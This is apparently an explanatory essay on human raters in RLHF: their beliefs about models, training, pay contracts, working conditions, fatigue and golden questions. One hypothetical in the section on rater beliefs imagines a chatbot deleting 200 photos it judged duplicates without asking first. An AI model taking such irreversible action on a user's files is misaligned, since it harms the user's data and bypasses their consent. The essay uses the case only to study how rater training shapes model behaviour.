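Raters also make assumptions that rating forms don't cover. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. A car trained on that preference learns to take the cliff road even if it steers imperfectly, and a small mistake there is fatal.

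A rater's mistaken belief can reduce the trained system's expected total reward. The loss has an upper limit in a simple case, where raters judge single actions without error given their beliefs and the system follows every preference. Let δ be the largest difference between the value a rater assigns to an action and the value they would assign under the belief that produces the best trained system. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on each later step relative to the one before. The loss is then at most δ / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, a misjudgment of 1 point can reduce the expected total reward by up to 10 points.

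In a simulation on a small grid with cliffs, the best results usually came from simulated raters who knew how often the system would move at random. When it moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who expected flawless control. When it never moved at random, the average return was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who expected random moves half the time. At 10% random moves, however, raters who expected flawless control did better than those with the correct belief (3.11 against 1.47).

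To test whether real people's beliefs affect their choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Attention checks left 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash leaned more toward caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed detectably from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

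Chatbots that act on a user's files raise the same issue. Suppose one response deletes 200 photos the model has identified as duplicates, and another lists them and asks first. Raters who think the model never misidentifies a duplicate will find the second response tedious. If they knew the model gets one in fifty wrong, most would probably prefer the second response, and the model would learn to ask.

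Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations and showing them the system's recent behavior between rounds of rating. Ideally, though, raters' beliefs about the system's abilities would match the best system that training could produce, not the current one, and nobody knows exactly how good that system will be. A video of old mistakes could make raters too cautious. Error rates on ordinary tasks would be fairer than a striking video of success or failure. The benefit to training is also unproven outside simulations, because the experiment with people measured their preferences but didn't train a system on them.

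### More accurate or only more alike

Training can improve judgment on questions whose answers later become known. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its volunteer forecasters to a lesson of less than an hour on reasoning about probabilities. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trained forecasters' accuracy scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's in each of four years. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found that a single training video or computer game reduced biases such as the tendency to seek confirming evidence, and that part of the benefit remained at least two months later. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

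Those results support giving raters practice with feedback on questions that have correct answers. They don't show that a lesson in probability helps raters judge something like a condolence letter.

The closest trial in RLHF shows why a developer should measure accuracy separately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. They randomly assigned ten people to each of three groups. One group learned to prefer the route that had collected more points by its end. Another learned to prefer the route whose decisions lost the fewest points compared with perfect play. A control group learned neither rule.

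Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the control group. The researchers then trained a reward model on each group's choices and checked whether it led to good play. Training raters improved the results for the rule about decisions but worsened them for the rule about points, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a technical weakness in learning from that rule. Both courses would have seemed successful if judged only by how well raters followed instructions.

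The raters also struggled to apply the harder rule in a new game, perhaps because the calculations tired them out. Changing only the question, for example from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a smaller effect but needed no lesson. The trial used so few people and such simple games that it is weak evidence of how large these effects would be for chatbot answers.

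Researchers can assess a calibration workshop in a similar way. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven raters coded chatbot responses before and after a workshop, and the researchers compared the raters' codes with one another and with a standard set by three experts. If the raters agree more with one another after a workshop but no more with the experts, they have only become more consistent. But every rater attended the workshop, so practice alone could explain an improvement. The experts' standard could also be wrong.

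Training raters to conform is useful when they stand in for the developer's staff, but it can also hide disagreements that the developer meant to record. If a trainer explains why the "right" label for a crude joke is "harmful", raters may learn to predict the trainer's answer, and those who find the joke harmless will learn to keep that to themselves.

A developer can test for this by randomly assigning new raters to get either the guide alone or the guide with training. Both groups then judge two sets of fresh items, one with independently established answers and the other with questions on which a representative sample of the public is divided. Suppose the untrained group gets 70% of the factual items right and splits 60 to 40 on the divisive ones:

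| Group | Factual items correct | Agreement on factual items | Split on divisive items | Agreement on divisive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 70% | 58% | 60–40 | 52% |
| Training that improves accuracy | 84% | 73% | 60–40 | 52% |
| Training that produces conformity | 70% | 58% | 90–10 | 82% |

Agreement rises under both kinds of training, so a developer that pooled the two sets of items might mistake the second for an improvement. If raters become less divided on divisive items, the developer should ask them privately why. Some may have noticed a fact they had missed, which is a real gain. If most say only that they followed the trainer's examples, the developer should drop those examples from the course and collect the opinion ratings again from people who never saw them.

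## Paying raters and setting their terms of work

A certified rater knows the guide but may still skim the hundredth pair of answers of the day. The developer sees only whether the rater chose A or B, and can't tell from that whether the rater spent four minutes or four seconds. If raters earn a dollar per choice, those who don't read the answers make far more per hour. Economists call this moral hazard: one side decides how much effort to make, and the other is harmed when there is too little.

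Employers can often spot careless work from its results. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder with preference data. Many comparisons have no right answer, so an unusual choice may be sincere. The trained model's performance doesn't identify a careless rater either, because it is known late and reflects everyone's ratings, often mixed with AI-generated data.

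### Pay as a contract

Liu and colleagues use a principal-agent model, economists' standard way of analyzing work that an employer can't observe. The rater gives real attention to a share η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. After seeing the contract, the rater picks the η that maximizes

G(w) − E(η)

where w is the payment, G(w) is how much the rater values it, and E(η) is the cost of the effort. The developer's gain is μ(η) − w, where μ(η) is the value of ratings made with that much care.

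In this model, extra care never gets easier, so going from 90% to 95% attention is at least as hard for a rater as going from 50% to 55%. Raters also dislike risk, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth less to them than $50 for certain. The contract has to be worth accepting, and it has to lead the rater to choose the level of care the developer wants.

The developer can't see how much care a rater takes, η, so it checks some of the rater's answers and bases the pay on those, which makes the pay depend partly on luck. If it could see η, it would pay for the care it wanted directly.

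Suppose a batch contains 100 comparisons, each takes three minutes to judge properly, and the rater values their time at $15 an hour. Judging the whole batch properly then takes $75 worth of the rater's time, and guessing takes almost none. The developer already knows the right answers to 20 of the comparisons and offers a bonus for getting at least 16 of them right. A careful rater, who is right 95% of the time, earns the bonus 99.7% of the time. A rater who reads half the comparisons and guesses the rest is right 72.5% of the time and earns it 32% of the time. A rater who guesses every answer earns it 0.6% of the time.

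Raters gain more on average from full care than from guessing only if 0.997 × bonus − $75 > 0.006 × bonus, so the bonus must be more than about $76. A bonus above about $55 is enough to make full care better for them than half care. The table compares an $80 bonus with other ways of paying and shows the rater's average gain after subtracting the cost of the effort.

| Pay for the batch | Full care | Half care | Guessing |
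|---|---|---|---|
| A flat $80 | $5 | $42.50 | $80 |
| 80 cents per comparison | $5 | $42.50 | $80, with time to start another batch |
| $80 for at least 16 of 20 right | $5 | −$12 | $0.50 |
| $2 for each percentage point above 50% right | $15 | $8 | $9 |

Flat pay and piece rates both reward guessing. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but then the developer needs a way to check that the rater is working.

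The threshold bonus looks good in the table only because the table has just three columns. A rater who can choose any level of care does best by reading about 86 of the 100 items, which still earns the bonus 93% of the time and leaves a gain of about $10 instead of $5. Making the last few items worth reading would take a bonus of around $740, because a rater who is nearly always right has almost no chance of failing. Raising the threshold to 18 of 20 cuts the required bonus to about $82, but a rater who reads everything will still miss it 8% of the time through bad luck.

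Pay that rises with measured quality doesn't have this problem. Each extra item the rater reads adds 90 cents to the expected payment and costs 75 cents of effort, so the rater gains by reading all of them. The drawbacks are that the careful rater now costs $90, and that a guesser makes about $9 from lucky batches because pay can't fall below zero.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure how much less the developer gets under each contract than it would if it could see how careful the rater was. When pay rises steadily with quality, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers checked, and that is the best rate any contract can achieve. With a threshold bonus, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Once n is large, quadrupling the checks cuts the first shortfall to a quarter and the second to a little under half. The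 shortfall exists because raters want compensation for the risk of an unlucky check. If they didn't mind risk, the right sliding scale would eliminate the shortfall, however few answers the developer checked.

These rates apply as the number of checks grows large, so they don't rule out a threshold bonus for a developer with 20 checks. Liu and colleagues also compared the contracts in simulations, not with real raters.

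The choice of what to check may matter more. Suppose careful raters split 70 to 30 on a typical pair of responses, and the expert who checks them is also 70% likely to prefer the more popular one. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for a coin flip, so a bonus based on that agreement would depend mostly on chance. In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to judge how careful the rater was, even under optimistic assumptions.

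They propose showing raters some items twice and paying for consistency, since careful people should mostly repeat their own choices. But a rater can be perfectly consistent by always picking the longer answer without reading either one. Their model doesn't account for this because it assumes that careless raters choose at random.

### What happened when researchers changed the pay

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally found just as many, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with $0.97 in the bonus group.

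The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A five-cent bonus had little effect. A target of 25% seemed to work about as well as one of 75%, but a target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Bonuses also helped people spot differences between pairs of images, but didn't clearly improve their transcription of handwriting or short clips of heavily accented speech. Workers read the handwriting with 95% accuracy without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but paying people more doesn't help them transcribe words they can't make out.

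Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses help on tasks where extra effort produces better work. In the two tasks where bonuses helped, people who took longer did better, but in the other two they didn't. The researchers recommend a small pilot at fixed pay, in which the developer plots accuracy against time spent. The pilot costs little, but it isn't conclusive, since people who take longer may also be more able.

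A bonus could help with rating tasks that take patience, such as checking that a summary matches its source. It won't help a rater notice a drug interaction they have never heard of, and the money could instead go toward paying a pharmacist.

In other experiments, such as Mason and Watts (2009), higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Ho and colleagues, who cite that study, suspect that their own workers responded differently because they didn't know how many errors they had to find for the requester to accept their work, and higher pay gave them more to lose. In support of this, workers who were guaranteed payment for finding one error found about 1.5 fewer errors than workers without the guarantee.

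Changes in pay can matter more than its level. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) offered workers bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for clicking buttons quickly or finding five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus had no detectable effect on performance when it stayed the same for both rounds. But when the bonus for the picture puzzle fell from 32 cents to 4, the change in workers' scores between rounds was 0.76 points worse than for workers who kept the 32 cents, with one point per difference found. Yin and colleagues think workers judge the second bonus against the first. A developer that starts a project at a generous rate and then cuts it may therefore get worse ratings than if it had paid the lower rate from the start.

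The usual worry about piece rates is that people will hurry. Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, had 2,700 MTurk workers type out fragments of Latin for ten minutes. All received $2, and some also received 1 cent or 5 cents per fragment. Both piece rates raised output by about 6%, and neither increased errors. Errors didn't increase even among 400 further workers whom the researchers told that nobody would check for typing mistakes. Fest and colleagues suggest that people take some pride in doing a decent job. (Praise didn't help, however. Workers who first read a message about how diligent they were produced 5% less.)

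This is encouraging about people but less so about ratings. A worker has to look at the letters to type a fragment, so carelessness saves little time, but a rater can save time by choosing A without looking at either answer.

Penalties are an alternative to bonuses. A job that pays $200 minus $100 for missing a target pays the same as one that offers $100 plus a $100 bonus for reaching it. *Your Loss Is My Gain* (de Quidt, 2014) reports an experiment in which 1,450 MTurk participants were offered the same pay, described with either a bonus or a penalty, for typing out distorted strings of characters. Workers were 25% more likely to accept the penalty version and about 6% more accurate under it. Raising the fixed part of the pay from 50 cents to $2 improved performance by a similar amount.

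The follow-up survey suggests that people thought the penalty contract was more generous, perhaps because they noticed its higher starting figure. Theory had predicted that they would avoid it, because losing money hurts more than failing to gain it. A developer that recruits people with such a contract is partly relying on a misunderstanding. As de Quidt points out, the effect may also fade in a longer job as workers get used to what they are actually paid.

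### Paying raters to agree

When there is no answer key, a developer can pay raters for matching one another. Shaw and colleagues (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes on MTurk, and according to Yin and colleagues, two schemes that tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers produced better work. Ho and colleagues report that one scheme punished workers for disagreeing with others, and that it was the only one of the four performance-based schemes whose results clearly differed from those under ordinary pay. The incentive was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents.

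The idea is reasonable if the question has a right answer that most careful people will find, because two people who read the same text will then give the same answer more often than a reader and a guesser will.

On a moral question, the same payment rewards raters in the minority for hiding what they think. Suppose 70% of careful raters find a joke about a stammer harmless and 30% find it cruel, and each rater earns 10 cents for matching another rater picked at random. Someone who finds the joke cruel earns 3 cents on average by saying so and 7 cents by calling it harmless. If half of the minority switch, the recorded split becomes 85 to 15, and the rest are under more pressure to switch because calling the joke cruel now earns 1.5 cents on average, while calling it harmless earns 8.5.

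The payment also penalizes raters who know better when a mistake is common. If 65% of raters prefer the confident but wrong explanation of why the bread didn't rise, a rater who knows about yeast loses money for choosing the right one. A platform can create the same incentive without an explicit bonus by giving less work to raters with low agreement scores, and a rater who depends on the income has more reason to respond to it.

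A developer can avoid most of this by rewarding agreement only on items where disagreeing would be a mistake. When it asks for opinions, it should pay for the rater's time and use questions that don't depend on values to check that the rater is being careful.

### Rates and contracts in 2026

Developers rarely say what raters earn, so outsiders have to rely on job advertisements and workers' reports, which give very different impressions.

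The advertised figures below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), the live job-board statistics in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, and 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The last figure comes from Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which union members wrote with the advocacy group TechEquity.

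| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, October 2026 | $400 | Advertised |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI, December 2026 | $300 | Advertised |
| Law, medicine and finance at Volga Partners, December 2026 | $24 | Advertised |
| Copywriting, through a recruiter for the data company Mercor | From $45 | Advertised |
| US data workers in the union survey | $15 (median) | Reported by workers |

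On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The widest gap it found was between $300 and $24 an hour, which may partly reflect different jobs within the same broad category.

A rater's earnings depend on the hours of work available as well as the advertised rate. An attorney who gets three hours of work in a month at $400 an hour earns $1,200 that month, and an applicant who completes the screening but never receives a task earns nothing.

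The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The respondents typically worked for contractors of large technology companies. They were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

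Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours but waits another eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour. The report also lists workers' complaints about unpaid training, sudden loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics.

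In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If a company pays only for the estimated time, the pay is in effect a piece rate, even if the contract describes it as hourly. For example, if the rate is $15 an hour and the company pays for four minutes, a careful rater who takes six minutes earns $10 an hour, while a rater who skims the task in three earns $20.

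These figures come from a union that campaigns on the issue, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Even in a random sample of 160, the percentages would be uncertain by about 5 to 8 points. The survey is good evidence that such conditions exist in the United States, but it can't show how common they are across the industry. It also provides little evidence about the attorneys and doctors in the advertisements.

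Better-paid work can be just as insecure. 凤凰网 reports on a writer who uses the name Katya for fear of retaliation. After losing her content marketing work to automation, she interviewed with an AI and got a job through Mercor, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample requests, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Nobody told her whose model the work was for, and managers referred only to "the client".

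She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. Mercor next offered her a job grading chatbot conversations. The introductory call began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid that this job would end too, so she kept working until she had to sleep.

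One person's story can't represent the roughly 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work on its platform each week, but it illustrates how an unreliable supply of work could affect ratings. A rater who may have no work tomorrow has good reason to keep rating tonight, even when tired. And when the client is anonymous and reachable only through a vendor, a rater who spots a flaw in the guide can't tell its writers directly.

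Raters may accept these terms because they have few alternatives. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do this work. People in that position can't easily refuse a contract, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the terms are fair.

### Fair pay and better ratings

A person who has to sit at a computer in case a task appears has given up that time, and the company that benefits should pay for it. This argument holds whether or not paid waiting improves ratings. Paying for waiting also need not be prohibitively expensive. If 100 raters are each paid for 29 hours a week at $15 an hour, the weekly bill is $43,500. Paying each of them for another four hours of waiting would add $6,000, or about 14%.

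It is harder to show that better terms produce better ratings. The pay experiments used short, simple tasks, mostly with people who would never work for the researchers again. No experiment had people compare chatbot answers for weeks, so the results can't show whether higher pay keeps experienced raters from leaving or makes raters with several jobs less exhausted.

However, the proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' experiment found fewer errors when they knew that their pay was safe. A few minutes of worry about one small payment is very different from months of worry about rent, so this result doesn't justify keeping raters anxious. But a developer that guarantees pay should give raters some other reason to be careful, such as a bonus for accuracy.

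More time and better training seem more likely to improve ratings than a higher hourly rate alone. A rater can't check a long answer against its source in two minutes, whatever the wage. In the proofreading experiment, participants found about 0.4 more errors for each extra minute they spent, which is consistent with this explanation.

A developer could test whether better terms improve ratings by randomly assigning 300 raters to three groups for two months. One group would keep its current terms, another would receive a higher hourly rate, and the third would keep the current rate but with paid waiting and no time limit per task. The developer would then compare the groups' accuracy on items with established answers and how many raters stayed. If the third group did best, the developer would have reason to fund paid waiting and untimed tasks before raising hourly rates. If neither change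 helped, unpaid waiting would still be unfair, but a company that had defended decent pay only as a way to get better data would have no argument left for it.

### Users who rate for nothing

Chatbot companies also get free ratings from users who pick between two answers. Cai and Li argue in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, because they know what they wanted and often know the subject better than a hired rater.

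The person who asked a question is not always the best judge of the answer. A woman who asks how to calm her mother in a care home knows better than any rater which answer she could act on. But someone who asks why their bread didn't rise doesn't know the reason, so they would have trouble noticing a false explanation.

Users also have little reason to choose carefully, since they already have both answers. The company can't readily test them with known answers or repeated items, because users ask their own questions. Cai and Li propose generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, without telling the user which is which, and counting how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If attentive people pick it 74% of the time, someone who reads the answers half the time and otherwise guesses will pick it 62% of the time, and someone who always guesses,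 50%. Over 50 votes, that means about 37, 31 and 25 picks. Chance typically moves each count by three or four, so the method separates readers from guessers much better than it identifies people who read half the time.

In one simulation, Cai and Li had 400 artificial users cast 50 votes each. They trained one model on all the votes and another on only the votes of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The model trained on all the votes beat the original model in 63% of comparisons, and the one trained on the filtered votes beat it in 67%. With other data, filtering raised the win rate by one to six percentage points. Filtering didn't help when the same model wrote both answers, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

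No people took part. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, so those users all had the same taste. Real users have different tastes, and the method can't easily tell a careless user from one with unusual preferences. Cai and Li acknowledge a version of this problem. A fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same pattern of votes as a user who would always prefer it but is attentive only a fifth of the time. Someone who likes the weaker model's short, plain answers could therefore lose their vote because of their taste.

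Cai and Li suggest that companies might reward attentive users with credits or badges. If the reward depends on how often a user picks the stronger model, it again rewards agreement, and users can earn it by choosing whichever answer looks more like it came from an expensive model.

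## Guarding against fatigue, carelessness and cheating

A careless hired rater can do more damage than a careless chatbot user, because the rater may supply thousands of ratings and the user only a few votes. When a rater's work gets worse, the developer usually sees only that it matches the answer key less often. The same drop can follow a long shift, boredom or a week of reading descriptions of torture, and a stern warning would make sense only for boredom.

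| Problem | Typical signs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Accuracy falls during a session and recovers after rest | A break or shorter sessions |
| Low effort | Wrong answers on easy items at any time of day | A warning and a retest |
| Distress | Avoidance or unusual verdicts on one kind of material, with normal work elsewhere | Other work at the same pay |
| Chatbot use | Generic written reasons, or choices that follow a chatbot's tastes | Clear rules and a conversation |
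| False credentials | Careful work with mistakes that a real specialist wouldn't make | A supervised test of knowledge and a check with the licensing body |

Deliberate sabotage is a matter for security staff, and the best general protection is to limit how much any one person's ratings can change the model.

### How judgment changes during a long job

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral or one of two rarer categories. After some training, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets each. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This decline isn't visible in the overall figure of 0.76, which counts as excellent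 by the usual convention.

Runs of identical labels also grew, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The researchers think two of the students had begun to label without thinking about each tweet. They may be right, but the longer runs are weaker evidence than they seem. About 43% of the final labels were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A careful rater who saw tweets in those proportions in random order would average runs of about 1.6, and a batch with fewer positive tweets could raise that to 1.8.

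Speed didn't explain the decline. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up most while agreement was still high, and they spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches stretched over more days, probably because of coursework deadlines, so this study can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of shifting standards or outside pressure.

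The figure of 0.98 is also suspiciously high. Three people working at their own pace would rarely stay within a minute of one another for hundreds of tweets. The labeling software hid each student's answers from the others, but they may have been sitting together and talking. If so, the later, lower figures are a better measure of independent judgment. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label it together in a shared session. Shared sessions would probably raise agreement, but the study can't show that they would raise accuracy, because it had no correct answers to compare the labels with. With only three raters, the pattern may also be specific to these students.

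A much larger set of records suggests that steep declines within a single session are rare. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reexamines the work of 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories. Only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first hundred pictures and the second. The job was short, though, so this is weak evidence about raters who work for many hours.

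An overall score can hide changes in a worker's accuracy during a session. One of those 18 workers was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for some 20 pictures, recovered completely and still passed nine of the ten attention checks, probably because only one check fell within the lapse. A developer can plot accuracy against position in the session to find the bad stretch, then discard it and keep the rater.

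A rater's standard can also change without any loss of attention. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which examples of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of a group of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. If the rater had been tired, it would have changed during the session, so a break wouldn't have helped. The developer would need to go over the guide again with the rater, or accept that their taste had changed.

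### Breaks and session length

Researchers have studied other kinds of repetitive judgment for much longer, with conflicting results. During the Second World War, radar operators spotted fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. Laboratory experiments found similar declines, and regulators wrote rules to prevent them. Under these rules, airport baggage screeners take a break every 20 to 30 minutes, and people who read cervical screening slides take one every 10 to 15.

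Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for the same decline in real medical work. They analyzed the decisions of 360 specialists who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women and chose when to rest. Across 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most specialists over two hours, their cancer detection rate stayed the same. They also sped up from 74 seconds per case to 55, and called back fewer women for further tests (4.66% at the start, 3.24% at the end) because they raised fewer false alarms.

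The order of the cases doesn't explain this. In part of the data, two specialists read the same batch in opposite directions, and both got faster and called back fewer women as they went.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which the rate of correctly detected cancers fell by only 5% over the first 100 cases, while the rate of false alarms fell by 19%. They also describe a study in which baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many planted threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

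Breaks can make people feel less tired without making them more accurate. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 mammogram readers examined 40 three-dimensional scans of varying difficulty, which took nearly two hours. About half had a break every 40 minutes. Those who took breaks reported less fatigue than the others (33 compared with 44 on a scale from 0 to 100), and their blinking also suggested they were less tired. Both groups were 87% accurate. The researchers didn't assign breaks at random, since the groups came mostly from different hospitals, and the readers had a median of ten years' experience. Among those without a break, the share of cancers detected fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second. That drop could be chance, but it leaves open whether breaks help accuracy.

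There is more sign of decline over whole days and weeks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes an analysis of 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists. The drafts resembled the supervisors' final versions less as the day went on. The resemblance partly recovered after lunch, but less so late in the week. Similar wording isn't the same as a correct diagnosis, so this is only indirect evidence of mistakes.

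*Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on shift work, suggests that findings about breaks may conflict because the jobs differ. None of these jobs involves comparing two chatbot-written essays. The mammogram readers were also experienced specialists who could stop when they liked, while a rater paid per task loses money by resting. It seems sensible to pay for breaks and let raters choose when to take them, but there is little reason to require one every 20 minutes.

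In the breast screening results, the specialists also became less willing to raise an alarm as a session went on, a problem that can affect even raters who aren't tired. Suppose raters flag 5% of outputs as harmful early in a session and 3.5% later. If the developer shows them all of model A's outputs before any of model B's, B will look safer even if the two models are identical. Randomizing the order prevents this. It also breaks up stretches of similar items, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends because repeating a label makes people tired and distracted. The paper also advises keeping every button in the same place and avoiding layouts that make raters scroll.

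### When a schedule looks like fatigue

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. About 65% of rulings favored the prisoner at the start of a session, and almost none did by the end. The share returned to about 65% after the judges stopped to eat. The study became a standard example of how hunger or mental exhaustion distorts decisions, but scheduling may partly explain the pattern.

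*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) shows how a judge who never tires could produce a similar decline in favorable parole rulings over a session. Favorable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.2. Suppose a judge who wants lunch won't start a case that looks too long. With five minutes left, the judge has time for 46% of the cases that will end in an unfavorable ruling but only 12% of those that will end in a favorable one. Favorable rulings therefore make up about 13% of the cases that fit, compared with 36% of all cases. The longer cases move to the start of the next session, where they raise the share of favorable rulings. When Glöckner simulated a judge who planned this way and decided every case without bias, the decline had roughly the same size and shape as the real one.

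Other critics interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, and that the judges didn't know the details of the next case. If so, Glöckner's explanation covers less of the effect. When he simulated judges without foresight, the drop was only about 15%, caused by the way the original analysis trimmed the end of each session. So the judges may have been affected by something besides the schedule, but probably by much less than the graph suggests. Chatziathanasiou, in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, goes further and calls the effect's validity doubtful.

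Rating platforms can create the same illusion. Suppose raters choose items from a queue and skip long conversations when they have ten minutes left in a shift. If users need several turns to get harmful output from a chatbot, short conversations will be harmful less often. The share of "harmful" labels will fall toward the end of every shift, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the raters have stopped paying attention.

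To avoid this, the platform should assign items at random, record skips and pay raters for finishing an item that runs past the end of a shift. The developer can then have different raters judge the same items early and late, much as the breast screening trial did by reversing the order. If the late verdicts still differ, the items can't be the reason.

### Golden questions and attention checks

To catch low effort, developers mix golden questions, which have known answers, in with ordinary ones. A rater's bonus or place on the project can depend on how well they answer these questions.

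*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the contract model from *How Humans Help LLMs* and derives two requirements for the questions used to check raters. Each question should have a nearly certain answer, because if careful people split evenly on a pair, the developer learns nothing from a "wrong" choice. One of the paper's bad examples is a pair of fairly similar short histories of the bed. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, or raters can be careful on the checks and skim everything else.

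They run a reward model over the unrated pairs and pick those where it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest that experts then filter the candidates, because the reward model learned from earlier ratings. If it learned to favor confident prose, then without this step a rater who notices a confident mistake will fail the check.

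Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two replies in nine cases. Two of the nine were checks, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions that looked like the other cases. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which reply to select, a common survey technique called an instructed attention check.

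| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who passed | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The golden questions separated the two groups by about 11 percentage points, and the instructed checks by 7. The theory predicts this, but with so few people and only seven ordinary items each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

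The instructed checks may also have caught attentive people, because the extra sentence was part of the user's request. In one case, the user asked for ways to use social media to hurt a former partner, and the extra sentence told raters to select the reply that explained how. The task was to choose the safer reply, so raters who took the sentence for part of the user's message would have failed the check by choosing correctly.

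The raters who failed the golden questions scored 81.1%, far better than guessing. If people who pass get 92.2% right and guessers get 50%, a person could get that score by reading about three quarters of the items and guessing the rest. Two golden questions are too few to justify removing such a person. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognize a small set.

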